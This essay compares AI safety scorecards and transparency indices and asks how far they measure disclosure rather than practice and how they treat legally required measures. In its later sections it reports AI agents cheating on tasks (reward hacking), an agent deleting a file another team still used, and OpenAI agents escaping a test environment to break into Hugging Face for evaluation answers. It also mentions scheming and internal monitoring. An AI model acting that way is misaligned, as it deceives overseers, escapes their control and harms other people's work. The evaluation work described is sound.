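Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. Averaging only the other three dimensions gives OpenAI 32.7% and Anthropic 29.3%, with Meta and Google DeepMind tied at 23.3%. Anthropic was the only company to document something close to an executive risk officer, and it scored 75% on that criterion, where the median was zero. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, but the revised version referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

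The last row shows that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That is nearly three times the median score. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could write much stronger frameworks without inventing anything new. They also note that the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria went to companies outside the leading five developers. The leaders may have something to learn from those companies, or companies with weaker models may find it easier to promise safeguards they don't expect to need soon.

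The 51% appears to be too low. Combining the companies' best provisions gives a score of 28% for risk analysis, the same as OpenAI's own score. The combined score should be higher, because several companies clearly beat OpenAI on criteria in that dimension. G42 scored 90% for specifying how secure its models must be, where OpenAI scored 10%, and Meta scored highest on risk tolerance. Correcting the figure would strengthen the argument that better frameworks are achievable.

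Differences of a point or two between companies mean little. Anthropic's score fell from 35% in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings to 34% in March 2026, but the paper assesses a version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so the lost point probably came from SaferAI's rescoring rather than from anything the company did. Some governance figures also differ between the paper's results table and its discussion. G42, for example, has 38% in one and 42% in the other, which would change its overall score by one point, as much as Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

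SaferAI has updated its ratings since March, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The March scores for three of the five leading developers apply to superseded documents. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April. OpenAI and xAI still had their 2025 frameworks when the Institute finished collecting evidence in June.

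### AI Lab Watch's seven categories

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman asks a broader question than SaferAI does. He lists actions that companies could take to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, then collects public information on whether they are taking them. The site's scores as of 13 July 2025 were:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
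|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
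| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

DeepSeek, the seventh company, scored 1%. The risk assessment category covers tests for dangerous capabilities and human uplift trials. Scheming is when a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. The security category covers whether a company is preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Planning covers what a company would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety proved difficult.

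A company's total is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by the category's weight, so companies with similar totals can have earned their points in quite different categories. Meta earned 0.27 points from risk assessment, 0.42 from scheming, 3.92 from research and none from the rest, so most of its 5% comes from research. Most of xAI's 3% comes from sharing information.

Stein-Perlman weights each item by its current importance for safety and by how much signal it provides. A very important practice that is hard to observe may therefore count for little, so the total shouldn't be read as the share of necessary safety work that a company has done. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and writes on AI Lab Watch, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the 2025 version,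 a reader asked why the site had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. He answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He last updated the scorecard on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it doesn't cover anything companies did in 2026.

### Hendrycks's objections

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, criticised the first version of AI Lab Watch when it launched in 2024. He mainly objected that the site advertised a focus on extreme risks in general but mostly measured preparation for rogue AI. In the training section, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check) as for red-teaming, which outsiders can assess. He thought two other categories rewarded much the same research,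 so it counted three times.

Hendrycks also thought that voluntary commitments earned too many points, since companies can easily break them. He thought the security scores were backward because they favoured young companies such as Anthropic over large technology firms with long experience of protecting data. He noted that the governance category gave points for whistleblower policies but apparently none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He wanted points for how companies behave towards legislation, and he thought the site was "a little too quirky" to put social pressure on companies.

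Stein-Perlman thanked him and called the feedback very helpful, but said he had some factual disagreements. He did not explain them in that reply, but offered to write a fuller defence if readers thought the comment showed that the project was full of mistakes. He was also willing to link to a good account of companies' records on policy advocacy if someone had written one. In the same discussion, he accepted another reader's point that some criteria required safeguards that current models might not yet need, and agreed that a company with a credible plan to introduce them later could deserve credit.

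Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025, so some of these objections no longer apply. For example, it no longer has a governance category. It still emphasises rogue AI, with scheming at 21% of the total and misuse at 12%, but the site now opens with its author's worry about existential catastrophe, which partly answers the request to be upfront. The scorecard still has no category for a company's conduct towards legislation.

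The other two scorecards cover some of what Hendrycks found missing. SaferAI has criteria for a risk officer and for internal audit, and the AI Safety Index has an indicator for policy engagement. His view of security also fits SaferAI's results, in which Amazon and Microsoft score highest for describing how they protect their models.

### How far the rankings agree

Five companies appear in all three scorecards. The table ranks them against each other, leaving out all the rest.

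| Company | SaferAI, March 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Google DeepMind is fourth on SaferAI's list and second on AI Lab Watch's, where it passes both Meta and OpenAI. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. It is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. With *d* as the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* as the number of companies,

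ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7.

Five companies are too few for that correlation to establish much, even though it sounds fairly strong. There are 120 ways to rank them, and 14 of those would match SaferAI's order at least as well as AI Lab Watch's does, so chance alone would produce a correlation this high about 12% of the time. Adding Microsoft, a low-scoring sixth company that both SaferAI and Stein-Perlman rate, raises the correlation to about 0.8. A correlation that changes so much when one company is added can't show whether the two methods broadly agree.

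The rankings also don't show how far apart the companies are. xAI comes last of the five on both lists, but its score is almost half of Anthropic's on SaferAI (16% against 34%) and about a ninth of it on AI Lab Watch (3% against 27%). A company with a limited safety programme can earn a moderate SaferAI score by writing a framework, but it gets much less from a scorecard that counts tests and published research.

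### Why Google DeepMind moves

Companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings raise the same problem, because agencies often disagree about the same firm. Research on those disagreements separates three causes: raters may cover different subjects (scope), assess the same subject differently (measurement), or agree on both but weigh the parts differently (weight). Each cause calls for a different response. A reader can undo a difference in weights by recalculating the scores, but a difference in measurement means that at least one rater may have the facts wrong or be measuring something else.

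Weights can't explain why OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind on SaferAI but below it on AI Lab Watch. OpenAI scores higher in all four SaferAI dimensions, so it would stay ahead under any weighting. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind still leads by 20% to 15% when all seven categories have equal weight.

The order of Google DeepMind and Meta depends more on the weights, but only in SaferAI's ratings. Meta scores higher there in three dimensions and lower in risk treatment. Google DeepMind would move ahead if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total instead of 25%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scores higher in every category, so no change of weights could put Meta ahead.

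Differences in scope explain much more. Google DeepMind's best category on AI Lab Watch is safety research, where it scores 56%, and it has the highest planning score of any company. SaferAI gives no credit for published research. Without those two categories, OpenAI would overtake Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch, by about 15.3% to 14.5%. Google DeepMind's weakest dimension in SaferAI's ratings is governance, which AI Lab Watch has no category for.

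Google's rank in SaferAI's own ratings also fell after SaferAI stopped counting research papers and system cards. Google ranked second in the first ratings, in October 2024, but was behind OpenAI and Meta by July 2025. The drop may have other causes, because SaferAI also added governance to its criteria and companies revised their frameworks between those dates.

Stelling and colleagues also attribute the difference over Meta and Google DeepMind to scope. They point out that other assessments count research and model cards, while theirs looks for explicit commitments, and Meta makes more of these on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. Scope probably explains most of the difference. But the Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's own indicators, and its reviewers put Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-), so the order can reverse even when two groups of raters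 look at the same kind of document. This may be a difference in measurement, if the reviewers penalised discretionary wording less than SaferAI did. They also read the newer frameworks from April 2026, so the companies' revisions may be responsible instead.

The security scores show more clearly that the raters measure different things. SaferAI gave Microsoft 49% for its security measures and Anthropic 40%, while AI Lab Watch gives them 0% and 3%. SaferAI assesses how precisely a framework describes a company's protections, and Microsoft's framework ties specific measures to capability levels. Stein-Perlman assesses whether a company is preparing for attacks by the world's best hackers. Microsoft could deserve both scores, though they look contradictory when both are labeled only "security".

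All three scorecards rate companies as poorly prepared for losing control of their models. The median SaferAI score for measures against this risk is 6%, no company scores above 8% on AI Lab Watch for preventing scheming, and Existential Safety is the weakest domain in the AI Safety Index. This agreement is more convincing than the ranking because it holds under different definitions and doesn't depend on the order of a few companies. However, the raters share a concern about this risk and may all set a high standard for it.

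### Shared evidence and the G42 framework

Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence when one borrows from another. The Future of Life Institute took both the indicators and the underlying evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI. It also used Stein-Perlman's tracking as the starting point for its indicator on technical safety research, adding later papers and companies he hadn't covered. At average weights, about 21% of the index (5/24) depends partly on material from the other two scorecards.

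The reversed order of Meta and Google DeepMind suggests that the Institute's reviewers don't just follow SaferAI's scores. But because they use SaferAI's evidence, they could repeat its mistakes. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the reviewers could miss it too, and the two low marks would look like independent confirmation. The Institute's index correlates at 0.9 with each of the other two rankings, but it isn't a neutral basis for judging between them.

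SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are a more independent pair because they use different criteria and mostly different documents, although Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch in places. One of those citations concerns xAI's Grok 4, which exceeded the cyber capability thresholds in the company's draft framework. xAI published the final framework a month after releasing the model and left out specific capability thresholds.

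SaferAI also had a conflict of interest in rating G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, because it had helped write the framework it was scoring. The conflict exists even if every score is fair. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes. G42 ranked third of twelve, and its highest marks include 90% for specifying security levels and 90% for promising to share information with governments and other companies. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind such scores, so readers can check them.

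One would expect a high score even without favouritism, because people who know the criteria well can help a company write a document that satisfies them. G42's 24% may therefore partly measure how closely its framework follows SaferAI's ideas about risk management. It does not establish whether G42 is safer than Meta or Google DeepMind, and neither of the other scorecards rates G42.

The conflict has little effect on the rest of the ranking. Without G42, the median stays at 18% and the other eleven companies keep their order. The combined score for the best provisions would probably fall a little, since G42 wrote some of them.

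The footnotes are more informative than the score about who drove a practice. They identify an outside organisation that contributed to G42's framework, which a reader could not have inferred from the 24%. They don't show whether G42 would have written a similar framework without that help, or why it sought the help.

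## How far do scores measure disclosure rather than practice?

All three scorecards rely heavily on self-disclosure, so a company's score depends on what it tells people as well as on what it does. The score is too low if the company keeps strong safeguards private, and too high if it makes strong promises but follows through poorly.

Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of undeserved credit because it released Grok 4 without the model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits) that it had promised. SaferAI scores only the written framework, so a company keeps its points for a promise even if it breaks it. Anyone could see that xAI's card was missing, but if a company promised to restrict which employees can copy a model's weights and then didn't, outsiders would probably never find out.

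The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also acknowledges that when a company discloses little, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It partly corrects for empty promises by using investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. Reviewers found, for example, that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud on whistleblowing didn't match their policies.

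The Institute deals with secrecy mainly by leaving out practices that companies rarely disclose. For example, the index has no indicator for how much a company invests in protecting its model weights. This avoids unfairly giving secretive companies a zero, but it also means that companies with excellent security get no credit for it.

Other raters do give zeros for silence, and a little arithmetic shows how much such a zero reveals. Suppose that a share *r* of companies have a safeguard, that a share *q* of those companies publish evidence of it, and that no company falsely claims to have it. Then

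P(safeguard | no published evidence) = *r*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *rq*).

If *r* is 60% and *q* is 50%, then out of 100 companies, 60 have the safeguard and 30 of those publish evidence of it. The other 70 companies publish no evidence and score zero, although 30 of them (43%) have the safeguard. A zero is more informative when *q* is high, as it probably is for practices that help to sell a product.

### The Institute's survey

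The Institute surveys companies to fill gaps in the public record, and it sent out the survey for the 2026 edition on 20 April. The Institute counts 35 questions, although the numbers on its contents page add up to 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing policies, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about external testing before release, and three about internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its models. This edition also asks about each external evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company and whether the evaluator depends on the company commercially.

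The emphasis on whistleblowing makes sense because only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. For Meta and Google DeepMind, reviewers had to rely on survey answers or related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. So a survey answer can raise a company's governance grade without changing anything for its employees.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the index's survey in 2026, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had not missed the survey since the index's first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing response may have contributed to the fall, but the reviewers had more serious complaints about xAI.

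The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores, averaging 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the other four. Answering may raise grades by giving reviewers more evidence, or companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

Answering the raters' questions also earns credit directly in the Information Sharing domain. At the indicator's average weight, the difference between an F and an A+ is 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points on the overall score. This is small, but seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Cooperating with outside raters is arguably a form of openness that deserves some credit, but a company could in principle earn that credit by admitting in every answer that it has no safeguards.

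Companies can also be criticised for what they disclose. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they disclosed nothing so specific for reviewers to criticise.

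### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis, partly because it thought it fairer for companies to control their scores by choosing what to publish.

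OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple came last at 13.3%. Wang and colleagues give the mean as 54% in the abstract of the published version and 53.3% in the results. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.)

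Those zeros don't show that 11 companies broke their word. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company could keep the others without leaving public evidence. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, but it would be surprising if none of the other 15, which include Microsoft, Google and the defence contractor Palantir, had one.

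Some of the study's scores were also generous. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking and related methods of identifying AI-generated content, many because they made no audio or image models for the commitment to cover. Where a commitment was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other actions undermined them. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

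Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it, and especially whether they acted differently because of it. That information is needed to judge what drove a company's practice, and OpenAI's score of 83.3% doesn't provide it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike the safety scorecards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index is designed to measure disclosure. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Some indicators cover topics that are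 also in the safety scorecards, including risk thresholds, external testing and whistleblower protection.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, ahead of Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller firms that, like IBM, sell mainly to businesses. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows the six companies that also appear in the White House study.

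| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 77% | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 67% | 41 | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | 60 | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | 64 | 95 |

IBM ranks last of the six companies on the White House commitments but first by a wide margin on the 2025 Transparency Index, while OpenAI drops from first to fifth. The two studies share two authors and a similar method, so the difference in what they measure probably explains much of the reversal. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, whereas OpenAI earned at most three. A company's transparency score depends heavily on which facts the raters ask about.

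The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. They also added four companies that were not in the previous edition. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores, and some stopped disclosing information they had previously given. For instance, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It lost a point for this, which is no evidence that its safeguards got worse.

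A similar problem affects an indicator closer to safety. It awards a point to developers that evaluate a model's risks before release and publish the results at release, and four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned it. A developer that ran equally good tests but kept the results private would score zero, the same as one that ran no tests.

### How much does taking part raise a score?

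Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index, down from 14 the year before, and averaged 54 points. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six from public information, and those companies averaged 25. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to private information that companies revealed in their own reports, but they also suggest that more open companies may have been more willing to take part.

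Six indicators concern things that are already public, such as a model's weights or terms of use, so a company's report could reveal nothing new on them. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one on the full index, which seems to confirm that the reports themselves made most of the difference there. However, every company earned two of the six points, and on the other four the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, so the companies that wrote reports may also have been considerably more open to begin with.

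Companies could also respond to their draft scores, whether or not they had written a report. These responses raised scores by an average of 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Some of that increase came from correcting the raters' mistakes, and some came from new disclosures.

The results on model weights show how quickly a disclosure score can change. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protections for model weights from 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024, while Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 described their protections in 2025. The two groups of companies differ, and the later test had one indicator instead of three, but Wan and colleagues say their index led some companies to disclose more.

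IBM scored zero in the earlier study and earned the point in the later one. It may have improved its security in between, or it may just have described what it already did. IBM had released the weights of its 2025 flagship model for anyone to download, so protections against theft could help only before the release.

### Evidence from inside companies

Some evaluators have seen more than the public has. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form, includes a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the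 models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Raters who saw only the public report would therefore probably have overrated the monitoring, even though Anthropic had described it at length. A company can still get undeserved credit for a longer disclosure if it chooses which examples to include.

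Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, which showed them more of the company's own account, but they did not test its monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

METR had much greater access for its next assessment because Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A rater can judge from a published framework whether a threshold is clear, but needs evidence about the models to judge whether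 they have crossed it.

Outside reviewers can examine a company from the inside only if it consents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind it, and all four also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Inside reviews can therefore correct the scores of relatively cooperative companies, but raters still have to guess about the others.

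### Testing the models directly

Testing released models requires much less cooperation. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the items private so that they don't end up in training data. A company can't improve its results by publishing a better policy.

One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

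OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These rates fit the companies' positions on the safety scorecards fairly well. Google DeepMind's results don't fit any single position, because its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate. The company has one published safety framework, so the quality of that framework can't explain the difference between the two models.

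The tests also reveal little about company process, such as who can stop a release or whether anyone monitors the models staff use internally. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is good evidence of how that model behaves in Gray Swan's scenarios, but not of how well OpenAI contains agents during its own tests.

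Direct tests are useful for attribution because a law that only makes companies publish more should not change how often their models cheat. If cheating rates fell after such a law, something besides publication must have changed, but better training methods could explain the fall as easily as the law could.

### When a law compels publication

Scores based on disclosure lack that protection. In the earlier illustration, 60 of 100 companies had a safeguard and 30 of them published evidence of it. Suppose a new law raises the share of those 60 that publish from 50% to 95%. Then 57 companies get the point, up from 30, although none has added a safeguard. A reader who treated the scores as a measure of practice would credit the law with 27 safeguards that already existed.

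The same law would make each score a better guide to what companies do. The share of silent companies that have the safeguard would fall from 43% to 7%, or three of the 43 companies that remained silent. Compulsory publication can thus make it easier to compare companies with each other but harder to compare their scores before and after the law.

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues aligned the Transparency Index's data indicators with the official template. They expect the requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward. Such a rise would be good evidence that the law had increased disclosure, but it would not show that companies had started choosing their data more carefully.

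In 2025, signatories of the EU Code of Practice already scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies, counting xAI, which signed only part of the Code, as a signatory. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code caused this gap, because it came out partway through their work and penalties did not yet apply. The more transparent companies may have been more willing to sign. The same gap in a later edition would not by itself show that the Code caused it.

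A publication law can also change what companies do. A company that must publish a plan may have to make one first, and under SB 53 a large developer must then follow it. Wan and colleagues found one sign that European rules had influenced the content of a company's policy. Google added harmful manipulation, which is a category in the Code, to the risks in its framework. A reader needs to know when a company began using a safeguard to tell whether it is new or only newly published. The company may have used it long before publishing the document that describes it.

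### Is disclosure itself a safety practice?

Defenders of these scores can reply that disclosure is itself a safety practice. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published evaluation, other developers can copy a good method, and customers can avoid a model whose risks its maker won't discuss. A public promise also gives people a standard to hold the company to. Critics could fault xAI for the missing model card partly because xAI had promised one.

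The reply is strongest for safeguards that work by informing people outside the company. Researchers can't use a channel for reporting flaws that they don't know about, so a low score for an unpublished channel is close to fair, although private bug bounties like Anthropic's can work for the researchers they admit. Eight of the 16 companies in the White House study scored zero on third-party reporting. Incident reports and evaluation results also do much of their good by reaching others, although some may need to go only to a regulator.

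The argument that disclosure is itself a safety practice is weaker for safeguards such as limits on who can copy a model's weights. These work equally well if nobody outside the company knows about them, and publishing too much detail could help an attacker. Wan and colleagues answer that companies can meet their indicator with little or no loss of security, and point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both met it. That is a good argument against complete silence, but the protection still comes from the safeguard, and describing it mainly helps outsiders judge it.

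If we accept that publishing is itself a safety practice, then a law that makes a reluctant company publish has improved its practice and deserves credit for the higher score. But crediting the law with the safeguards the company describes would take separate evidence that the company didn't already have them.

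## How do the scorecards treat measures that the law requires?

None of the three scorecards separately scores measures that a company takes because the law requires them. Under the published methods, a safeguard receives the same credit whether the law required it or the company adopted it voluntarily.

None of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators records whether a practice was compulsory. The closest is Stanford's AIR benchmark, which takes its list of risks from government regulations and company policies. It tests how a model behaves, whether or not those regulations bind the developer. SaferAI's scale measures how fully a framework covers each criterion, with no adjustment for legal duties. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU Code of Practice and suggest that future work could match the two to help assess compliance. None of AI Lab Watch's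 seven categories concerns legal duties.

### Legal notes in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets print the relevant legal provisions beside the evidence on each company. The previous edition covered the EU Code, and the Summer 2026 edition adds California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Before reading about each company's tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, reviewers read that signatories of the Code promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, and that the state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

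The Institute writes that this material "does not prescribe grading thresholds or function as an official rubric". It encourages reviewers to treat the notes as one of several reference points and to use their own judgement. The index has no formal discount for measures that the law requires, but one reviewer could require legal compliance for a passing grade, another could mark down a company that only complies, and a third could ignore the law. Since individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer did so.

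The notes also mix duties that companies already had with duties still to come. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, SB 53 applied but the New York and Illinois laws did not. The sheets often list all three under one heading, so a hurried reader could mistake a future duty for a present one. This hardly matters for judging safety, but it makes it harder to tell whether a company adopted a practice to comply with a law already in force or to prepare for one that was coming.

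Reviewers grade what a company has written or done, so a legal duty alone does not raise its score. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The Institute's evidence on incident reporting describes procedures that Anthropic set up to meet Californian and European rules. The entry for OpenAI, which cites the company's survey answers, records no written requirement to notify any outside body. If SB 53 covers both companies, as seems likely, both must report the same kinds of incidents, yet a reviewer sees a commitment only from Anthropic. A written procedure may still deserve credit because it makes a company more likely to meet the deadline, but that credit would be for preparing to obey the law.

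Whistleblowing policies show the same gap between a company's documents and its legal duties. The Institute rated these policies on 29 items, from 0 to 10, and gave 0 where it found no information. One item is whether the company updates an employee on an investigation within three months. OpenAI scored 10, Google 2, and Anthropic and Meta 0. SB 53 already requires monthly updates for employees who use a developer's internal channel to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. An Anthropic employee who makes such a report should therefore get an update well within the item's three-month limit, even though the company scored 0. The score may still be correct, because the item also covers reports that fall outside the statute. But the rating describes the text of a policy, so it can understate the protection an employee has.

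### What is voluntary about the EU Code?

The Future of Life Institute lists signing the EU Code under "Voluntary Cooperation", in the Information Sharing domain. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign, which must show in another way that they comply. The Institute describes the Code as especially useful until European technical standards are ready, in August 2027 or later.

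Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, Meta declined, and the three Chinese companies took no public position. Meta could still comply with the Act as fully as a signatory.

Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A company might sign because it approves of those criteria, or because following a ready-made code is the easiest way to satisfy a regulator. Either motive is about as likely to lead a company to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of the company's own concern for safety.

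The Institute says it uses the indicator because signing shows readiness to meet "forthcoming regulatory obligations". By June 2026, those obligations had applied for ten months and only enforcement had yet to begin. The description therefore fits a company that signed in the summer of 2025, before the obligations applied, better than one that signed later.

Another indicator under the same heading is a better sign of choice because it covers a voluntary scheme. In the G7's reporting scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, companies answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part, while Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Mistral did sign the document that helps it satisfy a regulator, and one would expect this combination from a company that responds mainly to legal duties. However, a single company's choice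 between two forms proves little, and a small developer may just not have had time for the questionnaire.

The index also records whether companies kept the promise they made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and it counts this as a voluntary commitment. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework, so a company that keeps the promise may also be complying with the law. The indicator treats a framework from 2023 the same as one from 2026.

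The index credits Mistral for signing the Code but gives it an F for having no published framework. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office, so if any of Mistral's models is large enough to trigger the Act's extra duties, the company may have a framework that outsiders can't see. The index would then be giving Mistral no credit for work it committed to by signing.

### Five kinds of Chinese rules

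The Institute gives Chinese law more space than any other, in an annex to the grading sheets and in a summary for each domain. It explains that some reviewers know little about Chinese legislation and might judge Chinese companies by the norms of America and Europe, where companies regulate themselves and publish documents about it. It also doubts that anyone can say whether an American company's voluntary promise or a Chinese draft law is the better guide to conduct. In the annex, the Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them.

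The annex sorts Chinese instruments into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | Legal force | Influence on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National binding rules | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Penalties under national rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service and prison | Companies must assess security before release, label AI content and keep records of training data |
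| Local binding rules | Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations on the AI industry (2022) | Binding, but subordinate to national law and mostly promotional | Companies that don't comply may lose subsidies, tax benefits or places in pilot schemes |
| Voluntary technical standards | GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI | None of their own | Regulators consult them when judging compliance with binding rules |
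| Draft rules and standards | Draft Shanghai standard on safety tests for large models | None | Companies learn what is coming and can prepare early |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None | Companies that follow it have better access to subsidies and government contracts |

Technical standards are formally voluntary, but ignoring them carries legal risk. The Interim Measures require providers to file their services with the authorities and assess their security, and the standard sets out a method for the assessment. If a company does not follow the standard, regulators may find that it has failed its duties under the Interim Measures.

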